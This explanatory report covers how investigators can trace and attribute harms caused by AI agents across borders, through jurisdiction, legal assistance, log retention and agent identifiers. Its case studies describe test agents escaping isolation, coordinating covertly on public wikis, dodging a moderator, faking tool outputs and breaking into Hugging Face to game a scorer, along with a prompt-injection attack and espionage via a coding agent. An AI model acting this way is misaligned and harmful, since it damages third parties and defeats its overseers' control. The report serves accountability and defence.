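# Cross-border investigation of harms caused by AI agents

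## What a cross-border investigation has to establish

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code environment or somebody's accounts, without a person approving each step. Bad advice from a chatbot usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly by deleting files, spending money or logging in to a stranger's computer. If the stranger is in another country, finding out what happened and who is responsible takes a cross-border investigation, and much of the evidence will be with companies that the stranger's own police and courts cannot easily reach.

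*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) defines an AI harm as cross-border when its impact, scale or causal chain extends beyond one state's territory. Small cases can meet this definition, such as Tran's example of a regional mayor in Australia who considered suing the US company OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, and it concerned a chatbot's statements rather than an agent's actions, but it raised the questions of which country's courts could hear it and which law would apply.

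AI systems act with different degrees of independence, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a practical threshold for counting one as an agent. Each of the 30 products it catalogues had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things on a computer instead of only conversing, and cope with loosely worded tasks. Twenty-one of the products come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. For investigators in most other countries, the developer's records of an incident are therefore likely to be in the United States or China.

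### The parties, and an example in five countries

The developer is the company that built the model or the agent. These are often two companies, because most agent products run on someone else's model. Nearly all those in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. The host is the company whose servers run the agent's program. The victim state is the country where people suffer the harm, and the home state is the country where the developer has its seat and where the authorities can compel it to produce records. The EU's AI Act defines its terms slightly differently. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a "provider" under the Act develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority.

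Suppose a furniture importer in Portugal subscribes to an AI agent from a small software firm in Brazil to find out what shipping costs on various routes. The agent's program runs on rented servers in Singapore and sends each step of its work to a language model that a company in the United States developed and runs. For two days the agent collects prices from public websites. Then it reaches the booking site of a freight company in Kenya, finds a staff password in an old public file, logs in and overwrites the week's bookings while copying out prices. Containers miss their ships as a result, though nobody at any of the companies meant this to happen.

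| Party | Role | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company, Kenya | Victim | The login, the overwritten bookings, the address of a server in Singapore |
| Server company, Singapore | Host | The name of the customer renting the server, and the server itself |
| Software firm, Brazil | Developer of the agent | The agent's program and tool settings, and the importer's account |
| Importer, Portugal | Deployer | The instruction it typed and the prices it received |
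| AI company, United States | Developer of the model | The text that went into the model and came out, with times and an account name |

Kenya is the victim state, and Brazil and the United States are both home states. No single party knows everything that happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes the same split in general terms: the company that runs the model sees the calls to it and the accounts behind them, but not what the agent does in the outside world, while the victim and the police see what the agent does there but not the calls.

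### Five questions

A cross-border investigation has to establish what happened, which agent did it, who set it to work, why it acted as it did, and who a court or regulator can hold accountable.

The freight company can establish much of what happened from its own systems, including when the login occurred, which bookings changed and how much was lost. But it may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. Chocron and colleagues point out that agents act through many of the same accounts and networks as people and leave many of the same traces. The company also can't count on the agent to identify itself, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI for 21 of the 30 products they examined.

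Investigators have to identify the deployer as well as the agent. The address in Singapore leads to the Brazilian firm, but that firm may have thousands of customers running the same product at the same hour, and only the account records show which of them typed the instruction. Investigators also have to establish what the instruction said, which matters as much as who typed it. If the importer had told the agent to break into the freight company's site, the case would be an ordinary computer crime committed with a new tool, even though the login and the damaged bookings could look exactly the same from Kenya.

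Investigators have to establish why the agent behaved as it did, and police work offers less precedent for this question than for the others. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. For example, training may have rewarded finishing the task so heavily that the agent treated a login page as an obstacle to get past. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a tool with no limit on where it may enter a password, or a web page with hidden instructions that redirect the agent. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's own processing, such as treating a password in a public file as permission to use it. A single incident can have causes in all three groups, and it is sometimes unclear whether a cause is a system factor or a contextual one. To test one explanation against another,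 an investigator needs the agent's activity log (the time-stamped record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls), documentation of the system, and information about the tools. Most of this evidence is in Brazil and the United States.

The explanation also helps establish who is responsible. A fault in training suggests the American company, a missing limit on the password tool the Brazilian one, and a reckless instruction the importer. Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the agent itself, because agents have no legal personality. Beyond that, there is little law to go on. Tran considers a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and finds that the local firm's liability is relatively clear but the American company's is unsettled. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the agent is a joint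 product, and neither company can fully control or see what the other contributed.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) ties foreseeability to the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. On that view, once the press has reported agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer ought to know that this happens. This is a sound reply to a deployer who claims that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, provided the deployer had some means of limiting the agent. It is weaker where thousands of agents influence one another on a shared platform. In that situation, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), investigators may be unable to trace the harm to any one person's choices.

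### Why a state may condemn what it cannot search

In *Investigative Jurisdiction*, Shurson (2025) divides a state's jurisdiction into the authority to make law, to decide disputes under it and to enforce it. The important distinction for an investigator is between making law (jurisdiction to prescribe) and enforcing it (jurisdiction to enforce).

Under its jurisdiction to prescribe, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has effects on its own territory, provided it has a genuine connection to the matter. Kenya may therefore make it a crime to damage a computer in Kenya, even if the person responsible is in another country. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) defines jurisdiction to enforce as a country's ability to compel compliance with its laws or to punish those who do not comply. It covers searches, seizures, arrests and orders to hand things over, and it normally applies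 only within the country's own territory.

Both halves of the rule go back to the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer after his ship put in at Constantinople. France objected, but the Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule of international law that prevented Turkey from applying its criminal law to the officer, even though he had been aboard a French ship. The court also wrote, in a sentence Shurson quotes, that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory, and Turkey could try the officer because he was in Turkey.

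Kenyan police would breach international law if they seized the server in Singapore without Singapore's consent, even if the agent's conduct was clearly a crime under Kenyan law. Searches and seizures are acts of government, and states, as sovereign equals, may not carry out such acts on one another's territory without consent. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime (Council of the European Union, 2025) follows this principle. Article 22 lets a state claim jurisdiction over an offence against one of its nationals, but under Article 5 nothing in the treaty entitles that state to perform functions on foreign territory that local law reserves for the local authorities.

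Ordering documents by letter instead of sending a police officer does not clearly avoid the difficulty. Most scholars, including Shurson, regard an order to produce documents as enforcement as soon as a state issues it, because it threatens sanctions. Others hold that enforcement begins only when the state punishes a refusal. Shurson also argues that the territorial rule should be loosened for digital evidence, within limits, and a number of states already act as if it had been. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) examines a further problem with remote searches, which is that police who do not know where a device is cannot know whose consent they need. In 2016 the United States amended its rules of criminal procedure to let judges authorise remote searches when someone has used technical means to conceal a device's location.

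When investigators know which state the evidence is in, the standard way to obtain it is mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. A central authority in the requested state checks the request against local law, and a court there then issues a binding order.

The requested state may first check for dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime under both its own law and the requesting state's. Under Article 40 of the UN convention, a state may decline to help if this requirement is not met, but it may still choose to help.

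For Kenya, this could mean separate requests to Singapore, Brazil, Portugal and the United States, each under a different law. Chatham House says the process often takes months, if not years.

### Three tracks

MLA serves criminal cases, so the routes open to an investigator depend on the kind of proceeding.

On the criminal track, police and prosecutors have the strongest powers. They can search premises, seize machines, arrest people and order anyone on their territory to hand over stored data. They also have the most to prove, because they need an offence and somebody who committed it. Article 7 of the UN convention requires states to criminalise access to a computer without right "when committed intentionally", and in the Kenyan example it is hard to say whose intention that was. Article 18 also obliges states to make companies liable for taking part in the listed offences, but each state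 can choose whether that liability is criminal, civil or administrative.

A regulator can demand documents and explanations from the companies it supervises without suspecting a crime, and depending on the statute it can fine them or order changes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Alabama subpoenaed internal documents on safety protocols and the supervision of staff as part of an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer-protection law (*L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur le piratage d'Hugging Face*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. These authorities are in the developer's own country, where refusing them has consequences. Foreign regulators have a harder time. Constantin (2026), in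 *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over intrusions by their agents, and lawyers were already contesting whether the AI Act reached that far.

On the civil track, the victim sues. A court can order the defendant to disclose documents and pay compensation, and the victim generally has to prove less than a prosecutor would. But the victim has to identify a defendant, find a court with jurisdiction and pay for the case. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) names two legal theories that scholars have proposed for suing developers: product liability, which rests on a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits a company made unfairly at others' expense. The paper also notes that no established doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents, so the freight company's lawyers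 would be arguing by analogy.

Each of these proceedings seeks a finding against somebody, whereas no-fault fact-finding seeks to learn what caused the harm and prevent it from happening again. Aviation is the usual model. Its Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, one of the methods Ezell and colleagues draw on, traces an accident from the unsafe act back through the conditions at the time and the supervision to the organisation's practices. In the Kenyan case, no-fault investigators would try to establish how a leaked password, an unrestricted tool and a model trained to finish its tasks combined to cause the harm, and they could do so without deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

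The two purposes conflict in practice. A company that expects a prosecution or a lawsuit has good reason to release as little as its lawyers allow, and staff may talk more freely to an inquiry whose findings nobody can use against them. But a report on causes does not compensate the freight company. A fact-finding body also has no inherent power to compel anyone, so it depends on what the developer chooses to share unless a statute or a treaty gives it access to the logs.

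### Agents under test

Some of the leading cases of 2026 involved agents that were being tested rather than released products. The Hugging Face intrusion came from an OpenAI evaluation, so no customer was behind it. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI avoue que ses agents IA hors de contrôle sont impliqués* (2026).

Such cases are still relevant because the victim is in much the same position. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was attributed only when Hugging Face's investigation converged with OpenAI's own. OpenAI held the decisive records, as it would have if a paying customer had been running the agent.

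When a developer tests its own agent before release, it is also the deployer under the classification in *Whose Risks Count?*, so an investigator who identifies the developer has identified both. Legal duties that begin only when a company puts a product on the market may not apply during such a test.

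## Discovering the harm and tracing it to a developer abroad

In July 2026 Hugging Face worked out within days that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it could not tell whose agent it was. A month earlier, the moderator of an old German-language wiki had deleted a batch of spam, and researchers did not publicly link the posts to OpenAI until three months later. The agents in both cases were being trained or tested, and nobody was better placed than OpenAI to recognise them.

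Hugging Face and OpenAI are both headquartered in the United States, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. Their case shows how tracing works between companies that are in the same country and already have a relationship. The wiki's case is closer to what most victims abroad would face.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, running with reduced safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online to start breaking into Hugging Face's production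 systems.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server and shut it down | |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | |
| 9–13 July | Agents prepare and carry out the attack | The intruders reach production systems on 11 July, and the company cuts them off on 13 July |
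| 16 July | | The company discloses the break-in, with the model still unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data | |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to the test, and they start shutting it down | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |
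| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the incident before it reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. A developer can hold the decisive logs without anyone there understanding them. If a foreign police force had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents were involved, OpenAI might have answered no in good faith.

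Detection worked better at Hugging Face. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Staff used their own AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours they had a timeline, a list of the credentials involved and a way to tell real damage from decoys. They still did not know which model was behind the attack, but thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement.

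More events of the same kind would probably not have helped, because a log of commands shows what an attacker did, but the commands look much the same whichever model wrote them. Hugging Face was also fortunate to have as many events as it did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside computing sandbox that the agents had used, then matched them against its own logs. If the agents had wiped that sandbox, the company would have had only its own logs.

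OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's test partly by luck. When OpenAI's responders began shutting down the test on 19 July, they had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files from a storage account that the agents had used at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

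Of the evidence in the case, the server name came closest to identifying the source. Hugging Face might eventually have traced it to OpenAI without the call, but it did not name any company in its statement of 16 July.

OpenAI (2026) updated its public statement on 28 July to say that its models had also used exposed credentials during the incident to get into four accounts on four other services. The later technical report also described a break-in to a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents took control of the customer's container (the sealed-off part of a server where the application ran) and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal says that its own platform was never compromised, so the second victim was its customer. This complicates an investigation, because tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would have led first to another victim.

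### What outside investigators could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine what its agents had done, which led to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Because nobody could read all of that in six days, the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to do so.

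They established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of setting up their message board, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's statement of 21 July had instead described models breaking in to obtain the solutions. Investigators could not have discovered the mistaken belief from Hugging Face's logs, because the evidence for it was in the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another.

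But METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show. They agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and on a period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's remit also didn't include judging OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation. Nor did it include finding out whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else, which is one of the first things a foreign authority would want to know.

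The investigators could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They did not get a set covering the vast majority of the agents on the message board until their third visit. Some of the evidence was also unreliable. Agents had faked the output of their own tools in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, mostly in small experiments. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the messages but could not rule it out.

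OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledges in a footnote that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The concern is reasonable, but it shows the weakness of an inquiry that depends on an invitation. Hugging Face, the victim, was in no stronger position. Fortune (2026) reported in August that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had personally asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' activity.

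### DseWiki, May to September 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking programmers that hardly anyone still edited, to pass each other answers to timed research questions. They apparently had permission to read the web but not to post on it. According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began saving copies under names starting with Z. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

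Wiki moderators have dealt with spam for decades, so the German wiki's moderator had no obvious reason to suspect an AI company. The agents' edits were discovered in late August by a group that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher. After the attack on Hugging Face, the group had gone looking for traces of agents on the open internet. They asked a language model what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on, and its suggestions included old wikis. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which reported more than 15,000 edits. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives a figure of about 18,000 posts.

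The group's evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the posters used names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody could have chosen those names. The wiki's server logs were public, and according to ICTbusiness, 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Visits from internet addresses that belong to OpenAI are stronger evidence. TechSpot lists them along with page requests from ChatGPT, but notes that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution.

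These clues make OpenAI by far the most likely source, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's. The company's spokesperson said it could not respond properly to a report it had not been able to review. The spokesperson also said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, which comes close to accepting that the agents were OpenAI's. The researchers were lucky to have this evidence, because most websites keep their server logs private.

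It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The two sources said officials had learned of the incident some weeks before the article appeared, and had kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Willison presumes OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, someone there knew by then that something was wrong, but may not have known where the agents had been posting. Four people also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

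The only established location linked to DseWiki is in Austria, although the press called it a German website. Satter and Seetharaman spoke to Helmut Leitner for *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. He is a retired software developer living in Austria who provides the hosting and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis. A separate operator runs DseWiki, but Reuters could not reach that person and does not say which country they are in. Austrian police could therefore start with Leitner, while a German investigation would first need to show a connection with Germany beyond the language. Leitner said that OpenAI had not contacted him, and preferred not to say whether he had spoken to the authorities.

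### Other sites and OpenAI's notices

Once the wiki was public, other people started looking for more sites the agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups, who had searched for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure research questions, such as queries about cancer rates in Iowa. All those Reuters spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites. One counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a link-shortening service at the University of Toronto and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but could not tie most of it to any company. Matching text can show that the same group of agents visited two sites, but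 identifying the company behind the group requires another clue, such as the visits to DseWiki from OpenAI's own addresses.

More serious cases followed. On 24 September, Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, described findings by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, about undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. The findings also suggested that agents might have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as recently as September. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies. The dates do not show whether the Australian bodies heard first from OpenAI or from someone else.

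Many victims may learn what happened only if the developer notifies them, which can take a long time. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and had said the review could take months. A company with that much data to search also cannot quickly tell a worried website owner that its agents were not involved.

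Like OpenAI, Anthropic found victims by checking its own tests. According to Calcalist, it disclosed that its models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

### When a customer is behind the agent

When an agent has been released, investigators also have to find out who deployed it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its publicly available coding agent, to spy on organisations around the world. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. It closed the accounts and warned affected organisations.

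In this case the developer, Anthropic, discovered the attacks. It could connect attacks on separate victims because they all ran through accounts on its service, whereas each target would have seen only its own intrusion. Because spies don't open accounts under their real names, Anthropic relied on further evidence to conclude that a state was involved. It published little of that evidence, so outsiders could not verify much of the attribution.

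When no company monitors an agent, its victim may have little information for tracing the operator. In February 2026, an agent published a blog post personally attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, after the maintainer rejected code it had offered. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers, so there was no agent company with a customer list to consult. Somebody later came forward as the operator, but anonymously. The companies that hosted the agent's code account and blog may have had an email address or a connection record, and whichever company supplied the model may have had an account. An investigator would have had to approach each of them separately.

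### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is information that travels with an agent so that other people can tell what it is and who answers for it. The simplest version is a label in the agent's web requests, which anyone can fake or leave out. In a stronger version, the company running the agent also signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks this cryptographic signature against a public key the company has published. Engineers have been developing one such system, Web Bot Auth, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. More ambitious proposals would link every agent to a registered person or company, so that a victim could report the identifier and have someone look up the deployer.

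Signatures would have helped most at DseWiki. OpenAI had allowed those agents to use the web, and Willison infers from their messages that their traffic went through a gateway under OpenAI's control. If that gateway had signed every request, the wiki's logs could have shown from the first day that the requests came from OpenAI. The moderator could then have complained to the company on 2 June, two weeks before the worst of the flood. Someone would still have needed to read the logs and understand the signatures, which is a lot to expect of a hobby site. It would be easier if the wiki's software checked signatures automatically and displayed the company's name beside each edit.

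Signatures would probably have failed at Hugging Face. OpenAI had no reason to give web identifiers to agents that were not supposed to reach the internet. The agents also relayed much of their traffic through other people's services, and a signature might not survive relaying. A developer could reduce the problem by signing everything that leaves its network, including traffic from systems it believes are sealed off, but agents that had taken over the gateway might be able to switch the signing off.

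The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had every reason to remove any identifier from their traffic. Claude Code runs on the customer's own machine, so they controlled the equipment that sent the traffic and could have removed an identifier before it reached a target. A registry's usefulness would have depended on how well it checked who was registering. Anthropic's account records were more useful to the victims than an identifier could have been, because the attackers could not use the model without going through Anthropic's systems.

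The maintainer already knew the agent's username and could read its blog, but had no link from the username to a person. A registry could supply that link only if code-hosting sites turned away unregistered agents. Even then, someone running free software at home could open an ordinary account and let the agent pass as human.

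## Records of what an agent did, and who holds them

Once investigators know whose agent caused the harm, they know whom to ask for records. The records they should request depend on the cause they suspect. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and match each group to the records that could confirm it or rule it out.

### Which records explain which causes

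System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes information to the model and carries out its commands). To examine them, investigators need the system prompt, logs from each part of the scaffolding, the technical documentation and a log of changes between versions.

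Investigators can settle some cases quickly by checking a change log. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a modification of the system prompt. Faults in training are harder to trace. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem.

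Contextual factors come from the particular job, so investigators need the user's prompt, the web pages and files the agent read, and details of each tool: its version, its permissions, any errors, and its state before and after the agent used it. Some of this evidence is missing from the activity log. An agent that operates a browser may log only screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

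Cognitive errors can occur when an agent observes its inputs, interprets them, decides what to do or carries out the decision. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to label visible failures, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. The most useful record for investigating such errors is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had missed the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

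The model's activity log contains its reasoning trace, outputs and actions, with their timestamps and identifiers. Leaving aside what is needed to re-run an incident, these are the only records relevant to all three groups of causes, so an investigator who can get only one set of records should ask for this log.

The framework dates from August 2025 and gives little attention to agents that keep memories or hand work to one another. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts and added several items:

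- Everything the agent read from its memory or wrote to it, because an attacker can plant text there long before it does any harm.
- The chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the job, including whose identity and login tokens the agent used for each action.
- The agent's autonomy at the time of the incident as well as the autonomy its designers intended. A user may have switched off an approval step that the documentation describes.
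- All messages between agents, since each agent may work as intended and the harm may still come from the way they interact.

The paper is about agents that attackers have compromised, but it notes that the same description could be used when the agent itself causes the incident. That seems right, since METR needed the agents' messages to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Following the list does create a security risk, because a log full of working login tokens would be valuable to a thief. A developer would do better to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each token, which identifies the token without letting anyone use it.

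### Who holds the records

In the example of the Kenyan freight company, investigators can obtain few of these records at home.

| Record | Usual holder | Can Kenya obtain it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs, changed bookings, backups | Victim | Yes |
| Published documentation of the model and tools | Anyone with internet access | Yes |
| Network records, the rented server's disk | Cloud host, Singapore | No |
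| Agent's program, memory, tool settings and scaffolding logs | Agent's developer, Brazil | No |
| Original instruction, permissions granted, results received | Deployer, Portugal | No |
| Model's inputs, outputs and full reasoning, exact version, safety alerts | Model developer, United States | No |
| Searches, purchases or other requests the agent made through outside services | Tool providers | Only from providers in Kenya |

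The freight company's own logs are still valuable abroad because they let investigators ask another company for its record of a particular connection at a particular second, instead of everything it has. That company may not know that its logs contain evidence of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

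A model's developer does not always hold the records of its use. Companies can use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and for Anthropic's most capable models, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* specifies that retained data then stays with the cloud provider. An order to Anthropic might not reach that data. Developers may also know little about what other companies build with their models. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found explicit provisions for downstream attribution, or tracing a model's use and output in other products, only at Microsoft and NVIDIA. The companies' internal practices may go further than their public frameworks.

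### How long the records last

The model developer's logs may be the first to disappear. Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through an interface called an API. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar limit for its own API. In both cases 30 days is normally a maximum, so an investigator cannot count on finding the logs even within that period.

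| Service | Prompts and outputs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days | Data needed by law or to protect the service or others from harm |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not kept after processing | Limited safety signals; content on the customer's side |
| Anthropic API, default | Deleted within 30 days | Data needed by law or to enforce usage rules |
| Anthropic API, zero retention, most models | Not stored, apart from legal and misuse exceptions | Results from safety classifiers |
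| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, including for zero-retention customers | 30 days | Flagged or legally required data |

Both companies keep some data longer if it relates to misuse. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic could hold inputs and outputs for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Investigators are therefore likely to find a better record of harm that the safety systems detected than of harm they missed, such as an accident that looked like ordinary work.

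Customers can also affect how long records are kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when a consumer deletes a conversation, the company removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, apparently when an organisation collects them through Anthropic's Compliance API. An investigator should ask which product the deployer used before assuming that the evidence is gone.

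OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches in 2026 to zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer normally does not store a business customer's prompts and responses. Even under this arrangement, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that look for misuse. On 9 June it also began requiring that prompts and responses be kept for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI previewed its own system for this problem on 19 August. OpenAI's automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that staff would see only the category and severity of an alert.

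OpenAI's approach protects hospitals and banks that cannot share their data, but it makes investigations harder. The content would stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Investigators would then have to get it from the customer, who may be the suspect.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The purposes include identifying risks and monitoring the system once it is in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Providers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so will deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

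None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that compares shipping prices would probably never count as high-risk. But if one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the regulation lets the EU's AI Office order that company to keep data needed to check compliance with the Act.

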